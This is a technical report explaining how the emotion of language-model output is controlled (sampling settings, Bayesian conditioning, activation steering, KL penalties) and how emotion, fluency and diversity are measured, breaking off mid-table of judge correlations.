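# Controlling the emotion of text from pre-trained language models, and what it costs in fluency and diversity

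## What it means to control the emotion of generated text

A pre-trained language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It generates text by repeating that prediction. Controlling emotion means making the text joyful, angry or sad on demand, without building a new model for each emotion. This is a form of controllable text generation. According to *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the text must satisfy the chosen condition while staying as fluent, helpful and varied as before. *Adapting a Language Model for Controlled Affective Text Generation* (Singh, Barkati and colleagues, 2020) lists uses including therapy chatbots, charity advertisements and medical summaries for the parents of babies in intensive care.

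Take the prompt "The train pulled into the station at six". Here are three ways to go on, made up for illustration:

- Neutral: "and about forty passengers got off. Most of them walked to the bus stop."
- Joyful: "and there she was at the window, waving with both hands, home at last!"
- Angry: "two hours late, again, and not one person in uniform had the decency to apologise."

The emotion differs as intended, but so does much else. The joyful version adds a returning friend and the angry one adds a delay, neither of which was in the prompt. The angry version also uses a stock phrase. If someone asked for a hundred angry continuations, eighty might involve late trains and rude staff, while a hundred neutral ones could be about anything. What else changes when the emotion changes, and does it change more as the emotional control gets stronger?

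*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) treats emotion as a matter of style, so changing the emotion should leave the content largely the same. This view suits rewriting, where there are facts to keep, but it suits open-ended generation less well. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes open-ended generation, where many continuations are acceptable, from directed tasks such as translation, where the input determines most of the output. An open-ended text can become angrier through its wording or its events, and a request for anger doesn't specify which.

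### How a language model produces text

The program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one, a random draw picks a token, and the whole calculation starts again on a text one token longer. For a token $l$ with logit $u_l$, the probability is

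$$p(l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{m}\exp(u_m/t)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and $t$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution.

To see how temperature affects token probabilities, suppose the text so far is "The train was" and only three tokens can follow: "late" with a logit of 2, "early" with 1 and "purple" with −1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. At temperature 0.5, "late" rises to about 88 percent and "purple" falls to about 0.2 percent. At temperature 2, "purple" rises to about 12 percent.

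Two other settings cut the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Setting k = 2 removes "purple". Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 that set is "late" and "early"; with p = 0.7 it is "late" alone. The number of tokens kept therefore varies with the context, whereas top-k always keeps the same number. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fixed k excludes good words where dozens would fit and admits bad ones where only one or two would.

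Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When they searched for a highly probable continuation, the text got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. Sampling from the full distribution instead produced broken sentences about "Bolivian Cavalleros". This nonsense comes from the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are drawn often enough to make a passage incoherent. Lowering the temperature reduces the nonsense but also the variety.

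Sampling settings involve a trade-off between quality and diversity even without emotion control, so an experiment must keep them the same across conditions. If the angry text were sampled at a different temperature than the neutral text, readers couldn't tell whether the temperature or the emotion control caused any loss of quality or diversity.

A language model turns tokens into logits through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer below, and the last layer's vector is used to compute the logits. The weights, which are numbers fixed by training, determine how each layer computes its activations. Because activations are vectors, one can average them over many angry texts or add another vector to them while the model is running.

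### Naming the emotion

Controlling the emotion of generated text requires specifying an emotion, but psychologists have not agreed on a basic set, as Buechel and Hahn (2022) point out in *EmoBank*. Paul Ekman's list has six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Only joy is plainly positive. Robert Plutchik's list has eight, in opposing pairs (joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, anticipation and surprise). Singh and colleagues built their system on Plutchik's list.

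The alternative is to use dimensions instead of categories. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from feeling powerless to feeling in control. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and agitated, and differ mostly in dominance. Buechel and Hahn had crowdworkers rate about 10,000 English sentences on these dimensions, then tried to predict Ekman-style ratings from the dimensional ones. For joy, anger and sadness, the predictions correlated with the ratings at least as well as human raters agreed with each other. The predictions failed for surprise (a correlation of 0.17, against 0.36 between humans), presumably because a surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant.

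Much of the older research controls only whether text is positive or negative (its sentiment), which is roughly valence alone. A method that reliably makes text negative may still be unable to make it angry rather than sad.

Emotions also vary in intensity, which Singh and colleagues let the user set between 0 and 1. With joy at 0.6, their system continued the prompt "Once upon" by describing a game as "so great, so much fun". At 1.0, it described the game as "so fun, so much fun I mean, so much FUN", which is more joyful but uses "fun" three times.

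Labelled examples usually come from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 58,009 English Reddit comments, each three to thirty tokens long. Raters marked which of 27 emotions, if any, the writer expressed. Three raters read each comment, and two more joined where the first three had no label in common. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94 percent of the comments, but three or more agreed on one for only 31 percent. All the raters were native English speakers from India, and Reddit's users lean young and male.

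Researchers often reduce the 27 emotions to Ekman's six, using a mapping that comes with the dataset. All twelve positive emotions become joy, so "joy" in many experiments includes gratitude, approval, desire and relief. Confusion and curiosity become surprise. The resulting classes differ greatly in size. Diallo and colleagues ended up with 19,440 examples of joy and 814 of fear. Some of the original labels are even rarer. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 39 examples of grief among the training comments with a single label. Models trained on this data therefore have far fewer examples of fear or grief to learn from than of joy.

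The emotion categories themselves may be too sharply separated. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes them as dividing up emotions that overlap and vary by degree, so two raters who choose different labels may both be right. Which emotions are hard to read also varies between studies. Grief was among the labels with the lowest agreement in GoEmotions, while *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports it among those with the highest agreement between human raters.

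### Whose emotion

Buechel and Hahn distinguish the emotion a text expresses from the emotion it arouses in readers. Their example is the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final", which a reporter states without emotion but which Italian and French readers will react to strongly. A text can also express an emotion its reader doesn't feel, since a furious complaint about a sandwich may make the reader laugh.

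A third candidate is emotion that the model itself might have. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotion words from the activations of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that adding them changed how the model behaved. They call these "functional emotions" and stress that the term does not imply subjective experience. Two psychologists, Goldenberg and Gross (2026), think even that term goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that fear reorganises how a person thinks, narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, while in the model they see concepts of emotion that influence the output without any such reorganisation. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because research on controlling generated text concerns the emotion expressed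 in the text, and a novelist in a good mood can write an enraged character.

Readers can agree on an emotion that the writer did not mean to express. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked people which emotions they had expressed in their own social media posts, which combined text and images, and then had other people guess. Individual readers matched the posters with an average F1 score of 0.47 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but matched one another at 0.57. For joy, the scores were 0.58 with the posters and 0.82 among readers. Machine-generated text has no author to ask, so "angry text" has to mean text that readers consider angry, or that a classifier trained on readers' judgements labels as angry.

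### Where to intervene, and how hard

Liang and colleagues group the methods by whether they are applied during training or during generation. For studying side effects, it is more useful to group them by what they change.

- The prompt: someone asks for anger in words, or places a short run of trained vectors before the text, and leaves the model as it is.
- The weights: further training on angry text, known as fine-tuning, changes the model's stored numbers or adds a small set of new ones.
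- The activations: during generation, a program adds a vector associated with anger to the numbers inside the layers.
- The next-token probabilities: before each draw, a program raises the scores of tokens that make an angry text more likely and lowers those of others.

All four are forms of conditioning, which means making the output depend on the chosen emotion as well as on the preceding text. The boundaries between them are a little blurry. Trained prompt vectors, for instance, involve some training, though very little. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that one such method updates about 0.1 percent of parameters.

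Methods that act on activations or probabilities usually have a control strength, a number that sets how strongly they push the text toward an emotion. Diallo and colleagues compare theirs to a fader on a mixing desk. Raising it intensifies the emotion, and setting it to zero restores the base model. A written instruction gives coarser control, through words like "slightly" and "furiously".

A control strength value means little outside its own method. Diallo and colleagues tested strengths from 0 to 0.35 as multiples of their emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues used 0.5 in one experiment, on a scale relative to the typical size of the model's activations. Affect-LM, an older system, has no upper limit. Control strength is also different from intensity, which is how strong the emotion in the text seems to a reader. Raising the strength generally raises the intensity, up to a point.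 Singh and colleagues print an Affect-LM sample with anger set to 5 that ends by repeating the word "hate" over and over.

### Fluency, coherence and diversity

That sample is certainly angry, but describing its faults requires separate terms for fluency and coherence. *SummEval* (2020), a study of how to evaluate summaries, defines fluency as the quality of individual sentences, whether they are well written and grammatical, and coherence as the quality of all the sentences together. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) still rates fluency sentence by sentence, without showing the judge the source article, because fluency depends only on the text being rated. When a text continues a prompt, its coherence also depends on the prompt, because the continuation has to follow from what came before.

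Papers use the term "fluency" more loosely than this suggests. Liang and colleagues include logical coherence in it. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) compares several wordings of the criterion, some of which ask only for correct grammar, while others also ask for good writing. The rater instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) count simple English as equal to complex English, so a dull text can get full marks. Two papers that both report a drop in fluency may therefore have measured different things. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found that dialogue researchers now use fluency as a criterion much less than they did in 2020, probably because current models rarely make grammatical errors.

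Sample-level diversity is variety of wording within one text, and set-level diversity is variety across many texts. Each of the hundred angry train stories could have varied wording while all of them tell the same story. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, also distinguish diversity of form from diversity of content. They asked people for sets of answers to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", which give the same answer in different words. Another set varies in content, ranging from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" They also found that settings such as temperature mostly vary the form, so raising the temperature would not necessarily make the train stories differ in content.

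Any of these qualities can turn up without the other two, as three more invented scraps show:

- Fluent only: "The train was late. The soup was cold. The train was late. The soup was cold." Each sentence is fine, but they do not add up to anything and they repeat.
- Coherent only: "Train late. Me wait. Train more late. Me wait more. Train no come. Me go home." The grammar is broken and the words recur, yet the story is perfectly clear.
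- Diverse only: "Ticket gravel sings otherwise beneath mustard, oblige seven timetable moons." No word occurs twice, and that is all one can say for it.

The last example shows why a diversity score shouldn't be trusted on its own. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) makes the same point about sets of sentences, noting that sentences picked at random can look diverse in both wording and topic. If a method pushes a model toward anger and the output becomes more varied, the text may have become richer, or it may have started to lose coherence.

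## Theory: why control should cost something, and how much

Anyone with unlimited time could get joyful text from a language model without interfering with it at all. They would let the base model write freely, ask a reader which texts are joyful, and throw the rest away. The surviving texts would be exactly as fluent as the model's joyful texts normally are. Practical methods try to get the same result without the waste, so comparing them with this procedure separates the costs of the emotion from the costs of the method. (Derivations and worked numbers without a named source are this report's own.)

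### The conditioning formula

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base model writes the text $x$, and $p(a\mid x)$ the probability that $x$ counts as having the attribute $a$, say joy. The product of the two is the probability that the model writes $x$ and that it counts as joyful. Dividing by the overall share of joyful text, $p(a)$, gives Bayes' rule:

$$p(x\mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a\mid x)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a)=\sum_{x} p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$$

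Since $p(a)$ is the same for every text, Bayes' rule simplifies to $p(x\mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) built PPLM on this relation in *Plug and Play Language Models*. PPLM takes $p(x)$ from a pre-trained model and $p(a\mid x)$ from a small attribute classifier, so the large model doesn't need retraining.

This formula has no control strength in it. To get one, raise the second factor to a power:

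$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)^{\lambda}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives exact conditioning. Above 1, the formula increasingly favours texts that are unmistakably joyful. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar formula, training one small model on desired text and another on undesired text, then raising the ratio of their probabilities to a power α. If both small models were perfect, that ratio would be proportional to the odds $p(a\mid x)/(1-p(a\mid x))$, so even α = 1 would steer the text more strongly than exact conditioning.

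Suppose the text so far is "She opened the letter and", and only four words can follow:

| Next word | Base probability | Joy score | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.0002 |
| laughed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.486 | 0.732 |
| smiled | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| sighed | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.027 | below 0.0001 |

For λ = 1, multiplying each base probability by its joy score gives 0.04, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.01. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.37, gives the new probabilities. The average joy score rises from 0.37 to 0.71, and at λ = 4 it reaches 0.85.

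Entropy, $-\sum p\ln p$, measures how evenly the probability is spread. It falls from 1.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at λ = 0 to 1.06 at λ = 1 and 0.58 at λ = 4. These values are equivalent to choosing among 3.8, 2.9 and 1.8 equally likely words. All four words are grammatical, so the text loses variety but not fluency. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds much less joy than raising it from 0 to 1, but removes more entropy.

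Conditioning can also raise entropy. If the base model gives probability 0.9 to a word with a joy score of 0.1, and probability 0.1 to a word with a joy score of 0.9, exact conditioning makes the two words equally likely and raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. Classifier-free guidance compares a model's predictions with and without a condition and exaggerates the difference. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) reports that this guidance typically lowers entropy but raises it when the two sets of predictions are poorly aligned.

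Guidance usually lowers the next-token entropy of an ordinary language model. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied it to Falcon-7b-Base on 32,902 examples, with the prompt as the condition, and mean entropy fell from 5.4 to 4.7. Guidance also reordered some of the top tokens, which lowering the temperature cannot do. These figures show that stronger conditioning on a prompt can narrow the choice of words, but they don't show how much conditioning on emotion would narrow it.

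### Rare emotions require a larger move

KL divergence measures how far conditioning has moved the distribution. For a new distribution $q$ and a base distribution $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

which is the average, over texts drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. Now take an attribute that a text either has or lacks. Exact conditioning removes every text that lacks it and makes each of the others $1/p(a)$ times as likely. The logarithm is therefore the same for every remaining text, and the average is

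$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p\big) = -\ln p(a)$$

If half of the base model's texts are positive, making them all positive requires a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. An emotion that appears in one text in a hundred requires 4.6 nats, and one that appears in one in a thousand requires 6.9. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that the write-and-discard procedure needs $1/p(a)$ attempts on average for each text it keeps. The KL divergence is the logarithm of that number. In the labelled comments that Diallo and colleagues used, joy is about 24 times as common as fear. If a model wrote the two emotions in that ratio, fear would require about 3.2 nats more than joy.

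No method can guarantee the attribute with a smaller move. For any distribution $q$ that produces only texts with the attribute,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\ln p(a) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

and the last term is zero only when $q$ is the exact conditional distribution. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the counterpart for graded scores. Among all distributions with a given average score, the closest to the base multiplies each probability by an exponential of the score. With $\ln p(a\mid x)$ as the score, this is the strengthened formula.

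A large KL divergence does not by itself mean bad text, because every text that is kept is one the base model could have written. The 4.6 nats are also the total for a whole text, or less than 0.1 nats per token in a text of fifty tokens. But an imperfect method has more room for error when the emotion is rare.

An attribute that is unlikely to begin with also takes a stronger push. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models a steering vector as a change to the prior odds of a concept, which adds to the evidence from the prompt on a log-odds scale. On that scale, a push of 3 raises an attribute's probability from 50 percent to 95 percent, but from 1 percent to only 17 percent. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions about five personas. The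 questions had one-word answers, so the result doesn't show how steering affects coherence.

### The averaging test

Suppose every output is either positive or negative. The base model's outputs are then a mixture of the two sets, and for any score $f$ that applies to one text at a time,

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = p(+)\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid +] + p(-)\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid -]$$

The base model's average perplexity must therefore lie between the averages of the two exactly conditioned sets. Suppose the base model's texts average a perplexity of 30, and the 60 percent that are positive average 27. The negative texts must then average 34.5. Exact conditioning can raise the average in one direction but not in both, so if steering toward positive and steering toward negative both raise it, the method is not exact conditioning and some of the increase comes from the method itself.

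In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, perplexity was 29.3 for the base model, 45.8 with positive steering and 45.9 with negative steering. This increase may not mean that steering failed the test, because the prompts differed between the conditions. Positive steering included prompts that nearly always lead to negative text, and negative steering included the reverse. A continuation that goes against its prompt in this way is rare and might well have a high perplexity even under exact conditioning. Liu and colleagues also used an α of 3.2, so they were not aiming for exact conditioning.

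A fair test uses the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring model throughout, and its classes must cover every output. If there is a neutral class and neutral text has the lowest perplexity, joyful, angry and sad text can all have higher perplexity than the base model's output even when the method works correctly. A test on emotions must therefore include steering toward neutral. Passing the test does not prove that a method is exact, because errors in different directions can cancel out.

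The test applies only to scores for single texts, so it does not cover diversity across many outputs. A related rule does hold for entropy. The average entropy of the texts in each class, weighted by how common the class is, equals the base model's entropy minus the entropy of the attribute itself. The average loss is therefore at most 0.69 nats with two classes and 1.95 with six emotions plus neutral, which is tiny compared with the 100 nats in a fifty-token text with 2 nats of entropy per token. Texts with a particular emotion, especially a rare one, may still be much less varied than the average. But if diversity falls sharply whichever emotion the user chooses, including neutral, the emotions themselves are unlikely to be the main cause.

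### Unavoidable and avoidable costs

Users who ask for one emotion are usually asking for a narrower set of texts, such as only joyful ones. If the model's joyful texts are more repetitive than the rest, exact conditioning preserves that repetition. Other losses of fluency and diversity are avoidable in principle. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) distinguishes between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. Classifier errors and an excessive λ give a method the wrong target, while disturbing the activations and choosing words without looking ahead make it miss the target.

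The effect of classifier errors grows with control strength. If a classifier gives some text twice the score it deserves, that text becomes twice as likely as it should be at λ = 1, relative to correctly scored texts, and sixteen times as likely at λ = 4. A string of exclamation marks wrongly scored as joyful can therefore displace text that is actually joyful. The base probability $p(x)$ makes such strings less likely, but its influence weakens as λ rises. Dathathri and colleagues warn that following the classifier alone soon leads to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so PPLM also includes a KL term and mixes in the base model's predictions.

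Even with a perfect classifier, a large λ shifts the output towards texts that are unmistakably joyful and away from texts whose joy is quiet or mixed. Some users may want this, but for those who don't, the variety lost by raising λ above 1 brings no benefit.

Choosing one word at a time causes trouble because the attribute belongs to the finished text. The exact rule for the next token is

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a) \propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(a\mid x_{\le t})$$

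where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $p(a\mid x_{\le t})$ is the probability that the text will turn out joyful once the model has finished it. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) derives the same kind of lookahead term for a general class of targets. Computing it would mean averaging over every possible ending, so many methods score only the fragment written so far. A story that opens with "I had been dreading the visit for weeks" may end very happily, but a classifier that reads only the opening will score it low. The method then loses a whole family of joyful stories.

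*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows how large the distortion can be, using a grammar rule instead of an emotion. The rule permits 17 strings, all equally likely under the base model, and only one of them, 00000, starts with 0. A word-by-word method checks only whether the string so far can still satisfy the rule. It picks 0 as the first character half the time and can then add only zeros, so it produces 00000 with probability 1/2 instead of the correct 1/17.

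Some of this distortion can be corrected. Loula and colleagues generate several candidate texts in parallel, weight each one to correct for the short-sighted choices, then drop weak candidates and copy strong ones. They tested this on computer code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. The methods that came closest to the exact target distribution also performed best. None of the tasks involved emotion, where the score is less precise than a grammar check.

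### Steering strength and unfamiliar activations

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations and may involve no classifier or explicit λ. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) give what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of this method. They study a perfectly trained toy model in which each concept is a separate set of words and every context contains words from only one concept. Their steering vector is the average activation for contexts with the target concept minus the average for contexts without it.

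In this toy model, adding α times the vector raises the logit of each word $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, up to a constant that the softmax cancels. $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the word after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. Steering therefore multiplies each probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$, which is the strengthened formula with a different score. Three results follow:

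- Most words become likelier as α rises, reach a peak and then become less likely. Only the words with the highest $M(z)$ keep rising. "Smiled" in the four-word example behaves in the same way, going from 0.20 to about 0.39 near λ = 1.4 and back down to 0.27 at λ = 4, because "laughed" takes over.
- The total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.
- For small α, cross-entropy (the average surprise at ordinary text, and the logarithm of perplexity) rises by $\tfrac12\alpha^2$ times the average variance of $M$.

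Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, find a matching rule for KL divergence. When the steering is weak, the divergence is half the variance of the changes to the logits. Doubling a small steering strength therefore quadruples the divergence but only doubles the gain in the attribute, so each further gain of the same size adds more divergence than the last.

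Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy to measure how well a steered model predicts ordinary text. A model that wrote only joyful text would predict ordinary text badly even if every sentence it wrote were excellent, so the rise in cross-entropy combines the unavoidable effect of moving toward joy with any real damage. Their conclusion that steering necessarily degrades overall performance therefore goes too far when applied to the quality of the generated text.

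They also show that at very large strengths the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt, which bears more directly on coherence. Real transformers rescale activations to a standard size before computing the logits, so an enormous added vector is nearly all that remains. In tests on eleven models, a joy vector at a strength of 200 put words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most likely next tokens. The share of outputs with the target concept mostly followed the S-curve for joy, depression and evil. Where it did not, punctuation had sometimes become the most likely token and the text had degenerated.

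Long before that extreme, steering may produce activations that the later layers have never processed. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, with probability one, no prompt reproduces the activations of a steered model. The proof relies on prompts reaching only countably many points in a continuous activation space, so a random shift will almost surely miss them all. This is as true of small, harmless shifts as of large ones, so a theory that predicts damage has to account for how far the activations have moved.

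*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that normal activations lie near a curved surface within the larger activation space, and that the rest of the model handles activations less reliably the further they are from it. It also assumes that a model's preference for a concept is independent of its utility, meaning its ability to give a coherent and relevant answer. For each question, the researchers take two answers, one with the concept and one without, and measure preference by the ratio of their probabilities and utility by the sum. As steering strength rises, preference grows linearly at first and then flattens, while utility is highest near zero strength and declines on either side. The researchers found the same pattern when they scaled fine-tuned weights up or down.

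The equations fit the measurements closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 would be perfect). But the curves have several adjustable parameters, and other mechanisms could produce similar shapes. The utility measure also counts only the two prepared answers, so a steered model that gave an equally good third answer would score lower. The tests covered psychopathy, power-seeking and a set of assorted concepts, but none specifically tested joy, anger or sadness.

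Repair experiments provide better evidence that unfamiliar activations do harm. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a second model on natural activations and uses it to move steered activations back toward the natural ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this improved the trade-off between concept strength and fluency, as scored by an LLM judge. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that safeguards that hold activations near their normal range also improve the text, without changing the steering. Its tests include steering toward fear and sadness. Neither repair should have helped if the whole loss of quality came from narrowing the output to one emotion.

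Adding a vector can also shift probability to words unrelated to the attribute. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) calls this leakage and shows that ordinary vector addition does not in general prevent it. Together, these accounts predict a useful middle range of strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that in every model and steering method tested, the share of successful outputs rose and then fell as strength increased, because outputs had too little of the concept at low strengths and were oversteered at high ones.

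### Why a KL penalty limits both damage and control

A common way to contain the damage is to reward the attribute and charge for distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

where π is the controlled model, $r$ is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty. With no penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, which is as undiverse as a model can get. With a penalty, the best solution is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If the reward is $\ln p(a\mid x)$, this becomes $p(x)\,p(a\mid x)^{1/\beta}$, the strengthened formula with λ = 1/β. A penalty of 1 therefore gives exact conditioning, and a penalty of 0.25 gives λ = 4.

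The penalty protects variety because texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the base model, which *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves for a simple training setting. It protects fluency to the extent that the base model is fluent, because it heavily penalizes text that the base model would rarely write.

The KL penalty limits control because changing how often an attribute appears requires moving away from the pre-trained model. Suppose the penalty holds the KL divergence to 1 nat per text. Making all texts positive when half already are takes only 0.69 nats. But if an emotion appears in one text in a hundred, 1 nat can raise its share to about 36 percent at most, and full control would take 4.6 nats. A penalty that works well for sentiment may therefore be far too strong for grief or fear. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement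 Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in planning tasks, where the penalty preserved diversity but lowered accuracy in training.

Loosening the penalty is also risky when the model cannot represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses attributes that a text either has or lacks. As the penalty weight β shrinks, any gain in the share of outputs with the attribute eventually outweighs closeness to the base model. If the model cannot represent the full conditional distribution, training then tends toward a few texts that reliably have the attribute. For example, a model trained to write angry text might keep producing the same complaint about late trains.

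Steering vectors also cannot, in general, produce the ideal distribution. Entesari and colleagues compared penalties on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using a reward for answers that people would prefer. Steering without a penalty scored 9.31, at a KL divergence of 162. A penalty based on the variance rule scored 9.60 at 47.5, which means that much of the divergence without a penalty did not raise the score. A penalty on the plain length of the vectors kept the divergence to 0.92, but the score fell to 8.39, below the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 unsteered answers.

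## How emotion, fluency and diversity are measured

KL divergence measures how much a method has changed a model, but not whether the text has become angrier, clumsier or duller. Researchers score those qualities separately, and most of the scores can look good even when the method has failed.

### Word lists, classifiers, judges and readers

The simplest emotion score uses a lexicon that lists words with the emotions people associate with them. The score is the share of a text's words listed under the target emotion. It doesn't account for negation, so if "happy" is listed under joy, "I am not happy about this" has one joyful word in six and scores 0.17.

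*Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013) introduced the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which covers Plutchik's eight emotions. Raters judged each sense of a word separately, but the finished lexicon gives a word the emotions of all its senses, as *From Once Upon a Time to Happily Ever After* (2013) explains. "Blast" would therefore have the emotions associated with both a party and an explosion. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) reports that the strongest emotion people associate with a word often changes when the word is in a sentence, even when its sense stays the same.

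Lexicons also miss emotion that comes from events. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) presents short emotional scenes written without emotion keywords, alongside neutral versions. Under the NRC lexicon, emotion words were slightly more common in the neutral versions (7.1 percent of words) than in the emotional ones (6.0 percent), and the scores did not distinguish the eight emotions. The same lexicon would, however, give a very high score to the Affect-LM sample that kept repeating "hate".

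A classifier trained on labelled texts outputs a probability for each emotion. It can learn that "not happy" differs from "happy", but it may fail on text unlike its training data. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six language models write 1,000 tweets each in ten categories, mostly emotions, without naming the category. A classifier trained on human writing had an F1 score of 0.77 on human text and 0.18 on the generated tweets. One trained on the generated tweets scored 0.77 on generated text and 0.21 on human text.

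The generated tweets therefore contain consistent cues, but not the ones the classifier had learned from human writing. Each tweet was labelled with the emotion requested, so it is less clear whether the classifier misread the tweets or the tweets failed to convey the emotion. Some of the gap may also come from the categories, since Alsadhan's table of human datasets lists no labels for disgust, trust or anticipation.

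Classifiers also label text that makes no sense. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) tests methods for controlling the sentiment, cuisine and tense of restaurant reviews. It reports that the standard classifier for this task assigns default labels to badly degraded text, so gibberish counts as a success if the default matches the target. The researchers therefore added an LLM judge, which found no fluent reviews among 20 outputs from one method.

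Errors can also depend on the writer's gender. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) covers lexicons, classifiers and LLMs, so prompting a model with a male persona might lower the emotion score of its text even if readers noticed no difference.

An LLM judge gets the text and a scoring guide in its prompt. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge to score emotion from 0 to 100. The guide reserves scores above 80 for intense, vivid expression and gives "I feel a deep sense of loss and sorrow" as an example of 85. A story about a widower who still sets two places at dinner would sadden many readers, but it might score far lower under this guide.

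Human readers are the final authority on whether a text is angry, but they are expensive, so samples tend to be small. They also disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that raters fully agreed on only 13.6 percent of the GoEmotions comments it analyzed. A majority label doesn't show this disagreement, so a study should report how far its readers agreed. It should also keep them from knowing which texts were steered.

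### How well automatic scores match human judgement

Inoshita and colleagues carried out the largest of the recent comparisons. They gave 2,000 GoEmotions comments and 2,000 EmoBank sentences to four LLM judges, 40 times each, for 640,000 responses in all. For each emotion, they compared the share of a judge's responses that chose it with the share of human raters who did. These are the rank correlations across texts, where 1 would mean the same ordering:

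| Emotion | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Sadness | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Anger | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Joy | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Nervousness | 0.06 | 0.13 |

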